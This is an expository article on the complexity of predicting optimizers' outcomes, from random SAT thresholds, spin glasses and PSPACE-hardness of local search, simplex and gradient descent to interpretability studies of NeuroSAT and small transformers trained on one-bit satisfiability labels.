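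*Tighter bounds on Komlós discrepancy* (Akbas and Sra, 2026) lowers the constant to 6.9013 and gives a short version of the proof. The proof works backwards from the box in which the final sum must lie. For each j, it defines a set K_j of positions after j vectors, such that from any position in K_(j−1), the next vector can be added or subtracted to reach a position in K_j. It then shows that none of these sets is empty and that the first contains the starting point 0.

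If we had an oracle for membership in these sets, we could find all the signs with n yes/no questions, using the same procedure as for SAT. At each step we ask whether adding the next vector keeps the running sum inside the next set, and subtract the vector if the answer is no. But each set is defined in terms of the one after it, so the proof doesn't provide a fast way to answer these questions. Karingula and Lovett likewise note in *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture* (2026) that their simpler proof doesn't establish a polynomial-time algorithm.

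Guo, Fang and Lu soon used a different method to find such an algorithm, with a constant above 8,000. Others reduced the constant to 135, then 99, and Akbas and Sra reduced it to 37.54. Hollom counts thirty days from the first proof to the last result in the survey, compared with 18 years for Banaszczyk's bound. The remaining gap is between 6.9013 and 37.54.

These cases suggest that a missing construction is weak evidence that the search is hard. Most of the gaps closed once someone found a better algorithm. Only the artificial ones have a proof of hardness, under the assumption that total search problems can be hard.

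### Random networks and the factor of two

For many random problems, probability theory gives the best value before we see the instance. Suppose we link each pair of n nodes with probability 1/2 and want a large independent set, meaning a set of nodes with no links between them. There are n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)/k! sets of k nodes, and each is independent with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2).

In a random network of n = 2^20 nodes (about a million), the expected number of independent sets is about 630 for sets of 33 nodes and about 0.002 for sets of 34. The largest independent set therefore almost certainly has 33 nodes, and a program can print "33" without examining the network. As n grows, the ratio of the largest set's size to 2 log n approaches 1.

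A greedy search takes any node, discards its neighbours, takes another of the remaining nodes, and so on. Each choice discards about half of the nodes, so the search ends after about log n steps, or 20 in this example. In 1976 Richard Karp asked whether a polynomial-time method can beat this by any fixed percentage. *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (2026) reports that the best known method is still exhaustive search, which takes n^(½ log n) steps. For a million nodes that is 2^200. (The paper discusses cliques, but the two problems are equivalent here because links and missing links are equally likely.)

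The factor of two also appears in sparse networks. If a network of n nodes has d neighbours per node on average, its largest independent set has about 2n(ln d)/d nodes for large d, as Gamarnik explains in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025). The best known fast methods find independent sets about half that size.

This shows how a predictor can be accurate about the best value without searching, and why such a predictor is of no use in a search-to-decision reduction. To find the set by deleting nodes, we need to know whether deleting a particular node lowers the best value from 33 to 32. The formula gives 33 for nearly every network of this size, whichever node we delete. Once we have deleted nodes in response to earlier answers, the remaining network is no longer a typical random one, so the formula may not apply to it.

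### The density of random formulas

A random k-SAT formula consists of randomly chosen clauses, each with k different variables. Its density is the number of clauses per variable. Nearly all such formulas are satisfiable at low densities, and almost none are at high densities. According to *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026), Carenini recently proved that for every k there is a threshold density where this changes.

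A simple calculation gives an upper limit on the satisfiability threshold for random 3-SAT. Each assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so with n variables and r clauses per variable, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^n × (7/8)^(rn). When r is above 5.19, this falls towards zero as n grows. The real threshold is lower, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average. Physicists predicted a value near 4.267 more than twenty years ago, and Achlioptas and Vorobyev prove that the threshold is at most 4.26679.

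As of 2025, the strongest proved guarantee for an algorithm on random 3-SAT covers densities up to about 3.52. Some methods without such a guarantee succeed in experiments at densities around 4.2. For three literals per clause, the gap is therefore partly due to limits on what theorists can prove about existing algorithms.

For long clauses the gap is much wider. The threshold is close to 2^k ln 2, but *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) reports that the best algorithm, by Amin Coja-Oghlan, works only up to about 2^k (ln k)/k. For k = 20, these are about 727,000 and 157,000 clauses per variable. Between these densities, a predictor that divides the number of clauses by the number of variables can correctly classify nearly every formula as satisfiable, but no fast method is known to find an assignment.

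The algorithm stops working near the density at which the satisfying assignments split into separate clusters. Within a cluster, many variables are frozen, meaning they have the same value in every assignment in the cluster. A method that sets variables one by one from local information can easily set a frozen variable wrong, and correcting it would require changing many others. Several families of algorithms provably fail at or before a constant multiple of this density, but whether all polynomial-time algorithms do is still an open question.

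### Spin glasses with and without a gap

Spin glasses began as models of magnetic materials with disordered interactions. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, each of n variables is +1 or −1, and every pair has a random interaction strength g_ij, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. We want to maximize

n^(−3/2) × the sum of g_ij x_i x_j over all pairs.

If we allow any real numbers whose squares add up to n, the maximum is close to 1 for large n. We can find it with a standard eigenvector calculation, and rounding the result to signs gives about 0.64. The true maximum over signs is about 0.763. Giorgio Parisi found a formula for it around 1980, and Michel Talagrand proved the formula in 2006.

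In 2019 Andrea Montanari gave an algorithm that comes as close as we like to this value in time on the order of n². It starts with all variables at 0 and moves them in small steps towards +1 or −1, using Parisi's formula to choose their size. The proof assumes that the model's near-best solutions include pairs at every degree of similarity, which physicists and mathematicians widely believe. So a fast algorithm can probably get close to the value that the formula predicts for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.

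The result changes when the score depends on products of four variables instead of two. If the variables can again be any real numbers whose squares add up to n, the best value under the standard scaling is about 1.794, but the best known algorithms reach only 2√(3/4), or about 1.732. Brice Huang and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a broad class of algorithms can't do better. The class includes algorithms whose output changes only slightly when the interaction strengths change slightly, such as natural versions of gradient descent that run for a bounded time. Their theorem covers a large family of spin glasses and gives the exact limit on the value these algorithms can reach. For a large random instance, a predictor could therefore report both the best possible value and this limit without running an optimizer.

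Formulas for the best value are also becoming available for more models. According to *What the Machine Invented*, the results OpenAI released in October 2026 include the Mézard–Parisi formula for diluted spin glasses, in which each variable interacts with only a few others.

### The overlap gap property

Most proofs that classes of algorithms fail on random problems use the overlap gap property, which David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan introduced in 2014. An instance has this property if any two of its near-best solutions are either very similar or very different.

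For independent sets, we can derive it by counting. Let L = log n, and consider pairs of independent sets that each have aL nodes and share bL of them. The expected number of such pairs is about 2 to the power

L² × (2a − b − a² + b²/2).

The terms 2a − b come from the number of ways to choose the nodes, and the rest comes from the probability that none of the relevant links is present. For a = 1.8, the expression is negative whenever b is between about 0.47 and 1.53, so in a large random network, two independent sets of size 1.8L almost never share between 0.47L and 1.53L nodes. Comparing pairs of sets gives such a gap for all sizes above about 1.71L. Theorists have extended the argument to sizes just above L, the size at which greedy search stops, by considering many sets at once.

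This obstructs algorithms whose output changes only a little when one link in the network is redrawn. Suppose the links are redrawn one at a time until the whole network is new, and such an algorithm finds a set of size 1.8L at every stage. The overlap between its current set and its first set then goes in small steps from 1.8L nodes to almost none, so at some stage the two must share about L nodes. But the same counting argument shows that sets from different stages almost never overlap by this amount, so the algorithm must fail at some stage or change its output abruptly.

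In *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, Huang and Sellke (2025) use such an argument for algorithms that compute their output with polynomials in the links. If the degree of the polynomials grows more slowly than (log n)², the chance that such an algorithm finds an independent set even slightly larger than log n tends to zero. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (2025) shows that greedy search is essentially the best online algorithm, meaning one that considers nodes one at a time and decides on each before seeing the rest of the network.

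None of this rules out an algorithm that works differently. A well-known exception is a random system of parity equations like the tests in Håstad's proof checker. Its solutions have the overlap gap property, but the usual method for linear equations finds one quickly. Many researchers regarded this as a special case because of the problem's algebraic structure. Li and Schramm then showed in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) that finding the shortest path between two nodes of a random network is another exception. Navigation programs routinely solve this problem, even though any two nearly shortest paths share either most of their links or very few.

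The overlap gap property isn't necessary for hardness either. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves, without using an overlap gap, that algorithms with stable outputs fail on a search problem. But Li and Schramm note that the property appears at the known computational limit in many random problems, including k-SAT and several spin glasses, so it is useful evidence about stable algorithms. It can't settle Karp's question, and nobody has shown that a polynomial-time answer to that question would imply P = NP.

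## Predicting what one particular optimizer will reach

We can predict the result of any polynomial-time optimizer in polynomial time by running it, even if the problem it works on is NP-hard. For example, finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard, but if a driver always heads for the nearest unvisited customer, we can predict the route by applying the same rule.

But if the optimizer runs for a month, we would like a prediction within an hour, and we might settle for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the round will be under 400 km.

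### Why no shortcut works for every program

Suppose someone offers us a predictor K. Given the text of any program and an input, K outputs whether the program will answer "yes" on that input within a million steps, and K itself never takes more than 900,000 steps. We can write a program N on which K fails:

1. N reads the text of some program M.
2. It runs K to predict whether M answers "yes" within a million steps when M's input is its own text.
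3. It gives the opposite answer.

Now we run N on its own text. If K predicts "yes", N answers "no", and if K predicts "no", N answers "yes". N needs 900,000 steps for K and a few more to copy the text and reverse the answer, so it finishes in time and K is wrong. (K's own program has to be short enough to copy in the remaining steps. The argument doesn't exclude a predictor that contains a gigantic table of answers.)

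The time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to 1965 work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, extends this argument to growing inputs. For example, there are yes/no problems that a computer can solve in n³ steps but that no method solves in n² steps. The theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. The limit also applies to coarse outputs, because K's output is already a single bit.

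The results that OpenAI released in October 2026 include a way to simulate computations on a one-tape machine in memory that grows roughly as the two-fifths power of their running time, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection*. Simulating ten billion steps would need on the order of 10,000 memory cells, but it wouldn't save time.

The theorem rules out a single shortcut that works for every program, but individual programs can still have shortcuts. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one by one takes n steps, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the result immediately. So we have to study each optimizer separately. The usual way to show that an optimizer has no general shortcut is to construct instances on which it carries out an arbitrary computation.

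### Local search from a given start

Local search on cuts can take exponentially many moves, so running it is not always a fast way to predict where it will end. But it needs little memory, because it only has to store the current cut.

The relevant class is PSPACE, which contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible witness in turn, reusing the same memory. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class. An example is deciding which player can force a win in a version of chess played on boards of any size, with the number of moves limited to a polynomial in the board's size. A polynomial-time method for such a problem would be even more surprising than P = NP.

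*A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (2026) defines the "standard algorithm problem" as outputting the local optimum that a given local search reaches from a given start. In 1988 David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that this problem can be PSPACE-complete.

An artificial example shows why. Let a solution consist of a counter and the complete memory contents of some computer, and let its score be the counter's value. Each solution has one neighbour, in which the computer has taken one more step and the counter is higher by one. The counter stops at a limit larger than the number of possible memory contents, so any computation that ends has ended by then. Local search from the computer's starting state therefore carries out the computation one step at a time.

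Every solution with the counter at its limit is a local optimum, so finding one is trivial. These optima all have the same score, so we know exactly what score the search will reach. But to know which of them it will reach, we need the result of the computation.

Natural problems can be equally hard. Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis introduced "tight" reductions, which translate both the routes a local search can take and the places where it can stop. They used these reductions to show that determining which locally optimal cut the search reaches is PSPACE-complete. *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) gives further tight reductions, including one for formulas with four literals per clause, where the search changes one variable at a time.

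It is easy to roughly predict the value of the cut that a local search will reach. At a local optimum, at least half the weight of each node's links must cross the cut, since otherwise moving the node to the other side would increase the cut's weight. Summing over all nodes shows that the cut contains at least half the total weight. So if the links have a total weight of 1,000, the search will end with a cut of weight between 500 and 1,000, whichever moves it makes.

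If no two cuts of a network have the same value, predicting the exact value a local search will reach is at least as hard as recognizing the local optimum where it ends. Anyone who knows the exact final value can tell whether the search ends at a given local optimum by comparing that value with the optimum's own. *Complexity of Local Search for Euclidean Clustering Problems* (2023) describes this recognition problem as a yes/no version of the standard algorithm problem. The yes/no version is PSPACE-complete for many problems too.

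### Several optimal corners

The simplex method provides a sharper contrast, because we can compute the best value of a linear program in polynomial time. The points that satisfy the constraints form a shape with flat sides, and if there is a best value, at least one corner attains it. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners, stopping when no neighboring corner is better. Under George Dantzig's original rule, each move increases the variable that adds the most to the objective per unit of increase.

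Suppose a factory makes two oils, A and B, which both earn €1,000 a tonne. It can make at most 3 tonnes of each and at most 4 tonnes in total. In tonnes of A and B, the corners are (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3). The method starts at (0, 0), and its route depends on the units we use:

| Units | First move | Second move | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A in tonnes, B in kilograms | to (3, 0) | to (3, 1) | €4,000 |
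| A in kilograms, B in tonnes | to (0, 3) | to (1, 3) | €4,000 |

In the first case, one unit of A adds €1,000 and one unit of B adds €1, so the method increases A first. In the second case, these values are reversed, so it increases B first. We can predict the profit without following either route, because the 4-tonne limit caps it at €4,000 and some plan clearly earns that much. To predict the plan, we also need to know the units and the rule.

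Following Dantzig's rule is easy with only two variables, but Victor Klee and George Minty showed that it can take exponentially many moves in larger programs. In *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2014), Fearnley and Savani prove that predicting the solution it reaches is PSPACE-complete. The yes/no question they study is whether a given variable belongs to the final basis, the set of variables that the method allows to be nonzero at a corner.

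The proof starts with a circuit that turns n bits into n new bits. Determining one bit of the result after feeding the output back in 2^n times is PSPACE-complete. Fearnley and Savani translate this into a problem about choosing an action in each of many states to earn the highest reward. Each simplex move on the matching linear program changes the action in one state, always making the change that appears to raise the reward most.

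The construction contains two copies of the circuit and a clock. While one copy computes, the other loads the result into its own inputs, and they swap roles at each tick of the clock. The clock is based on an older example in which Dantzig's rule takes exponentially many moves, and it ticks 2^n − 1 times before the method stops.

This theorem requires several optimal solutions. If there is only one, any fast method for linear programs finds it, and the simplex method must end there too. But its route there is still hard to predict. Fearnley and Savani's second theorem shows that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether the simplex method ever brings a given variable into the basis, and this doesn't require more than one optimal solution.

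The search for equilibria has the same structure. PPAD problems involve finding any unknown end of a path in a huge network, but finding the end of the particular path that begins at the known node is PSPACE-complete. Paul Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Rahul Savani used this to show that it is PSPACE-complete to find the equilibria reachable by the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games.

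A long run doesn't always make prediction hard, though. *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (2014) considers the shadow vertex rule, which can also take exponentially many moves. This rule starts with an objective for which the starting corner is optimal, gradually shifts it to the one we want to optimize, and follows the best corner as the objective changes. We can find out whether the rule visits a given corner by checking whether that corner is optimal for some mixture of the two objectives, which takes polynomial time.

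The simplex method usually finishes quickly in practice, so we can predict its result by running it. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that if we take any linear program and make small random changes to it, a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average.

### Greedy choices and shallow predictors

Many processors working at once might get a polynomial-time optimizer's result much sooner than the optimizer does. A problem in P is P-complete if every problem in P reduces to it by a very simple translation. If a parallel method with polynomially many processors could solve one P-complete problem in (log n)^c rounds for some constant c, every problem in P would have such a method, which most theorists doubt.

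One greedy rule goes through the nodes of a network in a fixed order and takes each node unless it has a link to one already taken. The result is an independent set to which we can't add another node. Stephen Cook showed that deciding whether the rule takes the last node is P-complete, as *Fast Local Computation Algorithms* (2011) recounts.

The reason is that each node acts like a logic gate. The rule takes a node exactly when it has taken none of the node's earlier neighbours. If we count taken nodes as true, each node is therefore true exactly when all its inputs are false. We can build any circuit from these gates. To translate a circuit into a network, we make one node per gate and link it to the nodes for the gates that feed into it. A node without earlier neighbours serves as a true input, and a node whose only earlier neighbour is such a node serves as a false one. The rule then takes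 the last node exactly when the circuit's output is true.

Other methods can quickly find some independent set of this kind in parallel, but finding the one that the greedy rule produces is difficult.

In this case even a rough value is hard to predict. Suppose we add a million nodes at the end of the order, each linked only to the node that represents the circuit's output. If the rule takes the output node, it takes none of the million, and otherwise it takes them all. The size of the set therefore depends on the circuit's output bit. *Greedy Sequential Maximal Independent Set and Matching are Parallel on Average* (2012) notes that approximating this size is P-complete. So an optimizer's value is not always easier to predict than its endpoint. It was easier for cuts because every locally optimal cut has a guaranteed minimum value.

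P-completeness matters for neural networks because a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of serial steps, however many calculations it does in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues from this that models built for parallel computation must fail on inherently serial problems. If P-complete problems are inherently serial, no predictor with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can predict the greedy rule's last choice on all large networks. Adding layers, or letting the predictor write out intermediate results, gives it more serial steps.

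This limit again applies to the worst case. For any network and the vast majority of orders, the parallel version of the greedy rule needs only (log n)^c rounds. With c = 2, that would be about 400 rounds for a million nodes. A shallow predictor could do well on randomly ordered networks but fail on those that encode a circuit.

It can also be hard to tell how far a greedy result falls short of the best one. *Raising NP Lower Bounds to Parallel NP Lower Bounds* discusses a fast greedy rule for finding a large independent set, which always takes a node with the fewest remaining neighbours. Edith Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe proved that deciding whether this rule can come within a factor of r of the largest independent set, if it breaks ties well, is as hard as any problem we can solve with polynomially many NP questions fixed in advance. NP-hardness returns here because the problem compares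 the greedy result with the best possible one.

### Gradient descent as a computer

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly changes a list of weights w in the direction that lowers a loss f fastest:

w ← w − η∇f(w),

where η is the step size. In online gradient descent, f changes at every step because each step uses a different training example. Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, prove that this process can carry out any computation that needs only polynomial memory, if someone chooses the examples and their order for the purpose.

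The main case is the support vector machine, a simple classifier. Each example has a list of features x and a label y of +1 or −1. In the simplest version, with a step size of 1, the update adds y·x to the weights w if y(w·x) is below 1 and leaves them unchanged if y(w·x) is above 1. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false, and 0 for a value not yet computed.

A short series of examples can act as an instruction. For instance, two examples are enough to reset a weight to 0. The first has the feature 2 in that weight's position, zeros elsewhere, and the label −1. It changes a weight of +1 to −1 and leaves a weight of −1 unchanged. The second has the feature 1 in the same position and the label +1, which raises the weight from −1 to 0. Other series copy a bit or compute a NAND gate, so one pass through the examples can evaluate a circuit. The last examples copy the output back to the input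 for the next pass.

It is therefore PSPACE-complete to decide whether the first weight ever becomes positive when the method repeatedly goes through the same examples. A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer. The argument about shallow predictors also applies to a single pass, since one pass is enough to evaluate a circuit.

The loss is much easier to predict, because the support vector machine has a single best set of weights and standard theorems guarantee that gradient descent gets close to it. Chatziafratis and colleagues write that the method is nearly converging when seen from afar, but "viewed up close, it exhibits astonishing complexity."

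For ordinary linear regression, we can compute the result of many passes without running each one. Each update is a linear function of the weights plus a constant, so a whole pass has the form w → Aw + b. Composing this map with itself gives the effect of two passes, and composing the result with itself gives four, so twenty doublings cover more than a million passes.

Chatziafratis and colleagues' proof relies on losses that change from step to step. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) constructs a single fixed loss on which a gradient method traces a program, but it needs a separate coordinate for every state the program can be in. *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (Bournez, 2026) gives a fixed polynomial update rule whose outcome is PSPACE-complete to predict. The rule performs the same computation at every step size up to 1 and in the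 limit of infinitely small steps, so smaller steps don't make the outcome easier to predict. However, Bournez doesn't show that the rule is the gradient of any loss.

On some losses, gradient descent may not stop in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that finding any point where it stops on a bounded domain is as hard as every problem in both PLS and PPAD. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves similar hardness for objectives that train a model to place similar items close together. Running gradient descent until it stops would solve these problems, so it can't always stop in polynomial time unless they are easy. We can still ask where it will be after a given number of steps.

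Even one optimizer step can take a lot of computation to carry out exactly. If each layer of a network squares its input, 60 layers turn 2 into a number with about 3.5 × 10^17 digits. *Why ReLU?* (2026) shows that for networks with polynomial activations, probably no polynomial-time method can determine even the sign of one coordinate of the exact gradient. Real training software rounds its numbers, so running it remains practical, but the prediction applies only to the rounded run.

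We may also want to know which settings will work best. *Computational Complexity of Data-Driven Configuration for Integer Programming, Clustering, and Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that choosing the best step size for a given collection of problems is NP-hard, even when each loss has only two variables. The proof uses losses made of quadratic pieces with jumps between them. Running gradient descent with one step size doesn't show which step size is best, because that depends on how the others perform.

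### The same loss at different weights

Gradient descent can also be unpredictable without encoding a computation. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) analyses losses such as ½(uv − 1)², where u and v are weights. The loss is zero whenever uv = 1, for example at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). From nearly every start, gradient descent reaches such a point if the step size is below a critical value, and doesn't if it is above. For starts near u = 3 and v = 1, the critical value is about 0.44.

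At the critical step size, starting points that are arbitrarily close together can lead to zero-loss points that are arbitrarily far apart, so measuring the starting point more precisely doesn't improve the prediction of the endpoint. We can still predict a final loss of zero for nearly every starting point that converges. With much smaller steps, the endpoint is also stable under small changes to the starting point.

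The value is harder to predict if the loss also includes a penalty for large weights. Liang and Montúfar show that, with this penalty, the boundary between starting points from which training converges and those from which it doesn't is a fractal. Near this boundary, a tiny change in the starting point can determine whether training converges.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how sensitive real training runs are to small changes in the network. They made two copies of a small image-recognition network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. They then measured how much the loss rises along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A large rise means the two runs ended in different low-loss regions.

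Changing a single weight at the start was enough to cause this, although the networks reached similar performance. This fits the common practice of forecasting a training run's loss from smaller runs without trying to forecast its weights. The same small changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial weights' scale still led to a different region. A prediction of where the network will end up may therefore be much more accurate if it is based on the network shortly after training begins than if it is based only on the approximate starting weights.

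## Experiments on networks trained to predict coarse outcomes

A search-to-decision reduction works with any accurate predictor, however it computes its answers. Researchers therefore have to train a network on coarse answers and examine its internals to learn what it computes. If training on even a one-bit target can produce a network that searches for solutions, the argument that prediction needs an optimizer applies to some coarse predictors too.

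### A network trained on one bit per formula

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called NeuroSAT to tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. Each formula was labeled with a single bit, satisfiable or not, and the training data included no satisfying assignments.

A network could do well on ordinary random formulas by counting clauses. To prevent this, Selsam and colleagues generated formulas in pairs. They added random clauses one at a time until a conventional solver found the formula unsatisfiable, then made a satisfiable partner by negating one literal in the last clause.

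For example, x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1 is the only assignment that satisfies the earlier formula F. If we add the clause "x1 or not x2 or not x3", which is false for these values, F becomes unsatisfiable. Reversing the second literal gives "x1 or x2 or not x3", which is true for them, so the new formula is satisfiable. Reversing any literal in the clause that made a formula unsatisfiable always has this effect, because every assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses makes all the literals in that clause false, so it makes the reversed literal true.

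Formulas with 40 variables have almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, and the two formulas in each pair differ in only one literal. A more standard network that read the clauses as a sequence did no better than chance, even on its training data.

NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with a node for every literal and every clause, and each node stores 128 numbers. In each round, every clause node updates its numbers using messages from its literals, and then every literal node updates its numbers using messages from its clauses and its negation. After 26 rounds, each literal node produces a score, and the average score determines the answer. All rounds use the same update rules, so the trained network can run for more rounds and on larger formulas.

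On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT was right 85% of the time. It classified 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas correctly but only 73% of the satisfiable ones.

Selsam and colleagues could also read assignments from the stored numbers. They grouped the literal nodes into two clusters by the similarity of their numbers, then tested the two assignments that make one cluster true and the other false. For 70% of the satisfiable formulas, one of these assignments satisfied the formula. Luck can't explain this, because if a formula has ten satisfying assignments, two random candidates include one of them with a probability of about 2 in 100 billion. The clustering can't have solved the formulas either, because it doesn't use the clauses.

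We would probably get much less from NeuroSAT by asking it the questions in the SAT reduction. If each of the 41 answers were right with probability 85%, independently of the others, all of them would be right only about once in 800 attempts. (The true rate might be higher, because the formulas get simpler as we fix variables.)

The answer and the assignment also appear at about the same time. For several rounds, nearly all the scores lean slightly towards "unsatisfiable". Then, within a few rounds, they switch to a confident "satisfiable", and the two clusters separate. On formulas that NeuroSAT classifies as unsatisfiable, the scores keep leaning slightly towards "unsatisfiable" however long it runs. Selsam and colleagues conclude that the network searches for a satisfying assignment and answers "satisfiable" only once it has found one. However, it wrongly classified 4% of the unsatisfiable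 formulas as satisfiable, even though they have no assignment to find. It also recognized about 3% of the satisfiable formulas without an assignment that the clustering could recover.

### The same network with planted contradictions

Selsam and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on different formulas and called it NeuroUNSAT. Every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small groups of clauses that contradict each other. The groups had three to nine clauses. In the satisfiable partner, one reversed literal removed the contradiction.

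NeuroUNSAT classified 100% of the test formulas correctly. Its scores shifted to high confidence when it detected a contradiction, and 98% of the time the literals in the contradiction formed their own cluster. As far as Selsam and colleagues could tell, it had memorized the three patterns and had no general method for proving formulas unsatisfiable.

Both networks had the same design and learned from one-bit labels, so the difference in their behavior came from the formulas they were trained on. NeuroUNSAT could answer by recognizing a pattern. NeuroSAT's training data had no such pattern, and the most accessible evidence for either answer was whether it could find a satisfying assignment. This suggests that training on a coarse target leads to internal search when there is no easier way to predict the answer from the data.

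Such data may be unusual, since Selsam and colleagues had to design the pairs to remove easier clues. The network also repeats the same local update many times, a design that favoured search.

In a further experiment, the network was trained to predict, for each literal, whether some satisfying assignment makes it true. Its predictions were highly accurate after a few rounds, with no sudden switch. As with other questions fixed in advance, though, the answers for different literals may come from different satisfying assignments.

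### What the satisfiability networks compute

In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025), Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues trained several variants of NeuroSAT on either yes/no labels or complete assignments. They used clustering to get assignments from the networks trained on yes/no labels. The table gives the percentage of satisfiable 40-variable formulas for which they obtained a satisfying assignment.

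| Network variant | Trained on yes/no labels | Trained on assignments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| node per literal, LSTM updates | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| node per variable, LSTM updates | 52.2% | 66.4% |
| node per variable, simple updates | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| node per literal, simple updates | training failed | 48.6% |

An LSTM is a more elaborate update rule with a separate memory. An assignment provides up to 40 bits per formula, compared with one bit for a yes/no answer, but training on assignments raised the success rate by at most about 14 percentage points among the variants that trained successfully, and in one case the rate was slightly lower. The comparison isn't quite even, because the yes/no networks were trained on small formulas first and then on larger ones.

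The stored numbers encode a good assignment even when no assignment satisfies the formula. A random assignment violates about 21 of the 228 clauses in an unsatisfiable test formula, while the assignment decoded from the best yes/no network violated 2.62 on average. The minimum is 1, because these formulas are satisfiable without their last clause. Mojžíšek and colleagues therefore interpret the networks as approximately maximizing the number of satisfied clauses. If they are right, training on a decision question produced something close to a method for the corresponding value question.

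Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out many of NeuroSAT's steps in *Concept Learning in the Wild* by running the original network for 500 rounds on random 3-SAT formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables. The assignment they decoded after the first round gives each variable the value that makes most of its literals true. By about round 30, a single weighted sum of the 128 numbers representing a literal shows both its value and roughly how many clauses depend on it alone. From then on, NeuroSAT changes fewer than two variables per round on average, mostly variables that few or no clauses depend on.

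This resembles WalkSAT, a hand-written local search that repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and changes the value of one of its variables. NeuroSAT found assignments for all the random formulas with up to 3.8 clauses per variable, but for only 67% of those with 4.0 and 43% of those with 4.25, which is close to the satisfiability threshold.

Shoham and colleagues used their findings to change WalkSAT's rule for choosing variables, which made it about 1.5 times faster. They also trained a simpler network with 91% fewer parameters. It learned nothing useful from yes/no labels but did learn when trained to reproduce NeuroSAT's stored numbers. At density 4.25 it solved 16% of the formulas.

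### Whether the network uses the solution it contains

A network could compute an assignment as a by-product and base its answer on something else. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, note that reading a feature from a network's activations doesn't show that the feature causes the network's output. The timing in NeuroSAT hints at a causal role, as does Shoham and colleagues' finding that the record of how many clauses depend on each variable is less accurate in failed runs. But a poor record could be a cause or a result of the failure. A direct test would be to overwrite the stored assignment with a wrong one and check whether the answer changes.

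Palumbo and colleagues ran a similar test on a much smaller problem. They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to classify formulas with five variables and ten clauses of two literals each. It reached 99.76% accuracy. The first layer collects the two literals of each clause. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and strong activity in any one of them makes the network output "satisfiable". Together these neurons check all 32 possible assignments, which amounts to exhaustive search in parallel.

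To test this explanation, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a program that computes from the formula which neurons should be active, then replaced the real activity with the program's output. The network's final answer changed for at most about 0.3% of formulas. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the evaluations than decoding alone would be.

The explanation is still incomplete. For about 31% of formulas, the program was wrong about at least one neuron. It also had to set the active neurons to an artificially high level, and without this adjustment about 13% of the answers changed. The same method could not work for larger formulas, because 40 variables have about a trillion assignments.

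### Larger formulas and unfamiliar ones

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with at most 40 variables. On formulas with 200 variables, it solved under 10% of the satisfiable ones in 26 rounds and 25% in about four times as many rounds. They also translated problems about small graphs, such as finding cliques, into formulas. After 512 rounds, they could decode solutions for 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable ones. This shows that the procedure transfers to other kinds of formula, but the graphs averaged only ten nodes, so it does not show that the procedure works on large problems.

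The best networks of Mojžíšek and colleagues show a similar decline. A network trained on formulas with up to 40 variables solved 79% of satisfiable formulas of that size, 48% of those with 100 variables, 17% with 200 and 3% with 400. Training on formulas with up to 100 variables raised the share solved at 400 variables to 36.5%. These networks learned from assignments, so we can't infer from their results how well yes/no training transfers.

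*Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) reports that a network trained on easy 3-SAT formulas found better assignments for harder ones as its training set grew, and that its assignments stayed much better than random ones. Beating random assignments is a low standard for 3-SAT, since they already satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses on average.

NeuroSAT cannot distinguish some satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, however long it runs. Suppose six variables form a ring, and neighbours must have different values. We can write each condition as two clauses, "x or y" and "not x or not y". Alternating values satisfy all 12 clauses. If the variables instead form two rings of three, there are again 12 clauses, but no assignment satisfies them all. In both formulas, every literal occurs in two clauses, each with one other literal. NeuroSAT starts all literal nodes with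 the same numbers, so they receive the same messages and stay identical in every round. It therefore gives both formulas the same answer and must be wrong about one. The networks of Mojžíšek and colleagues start with random numbers, which breaks the symmetry.

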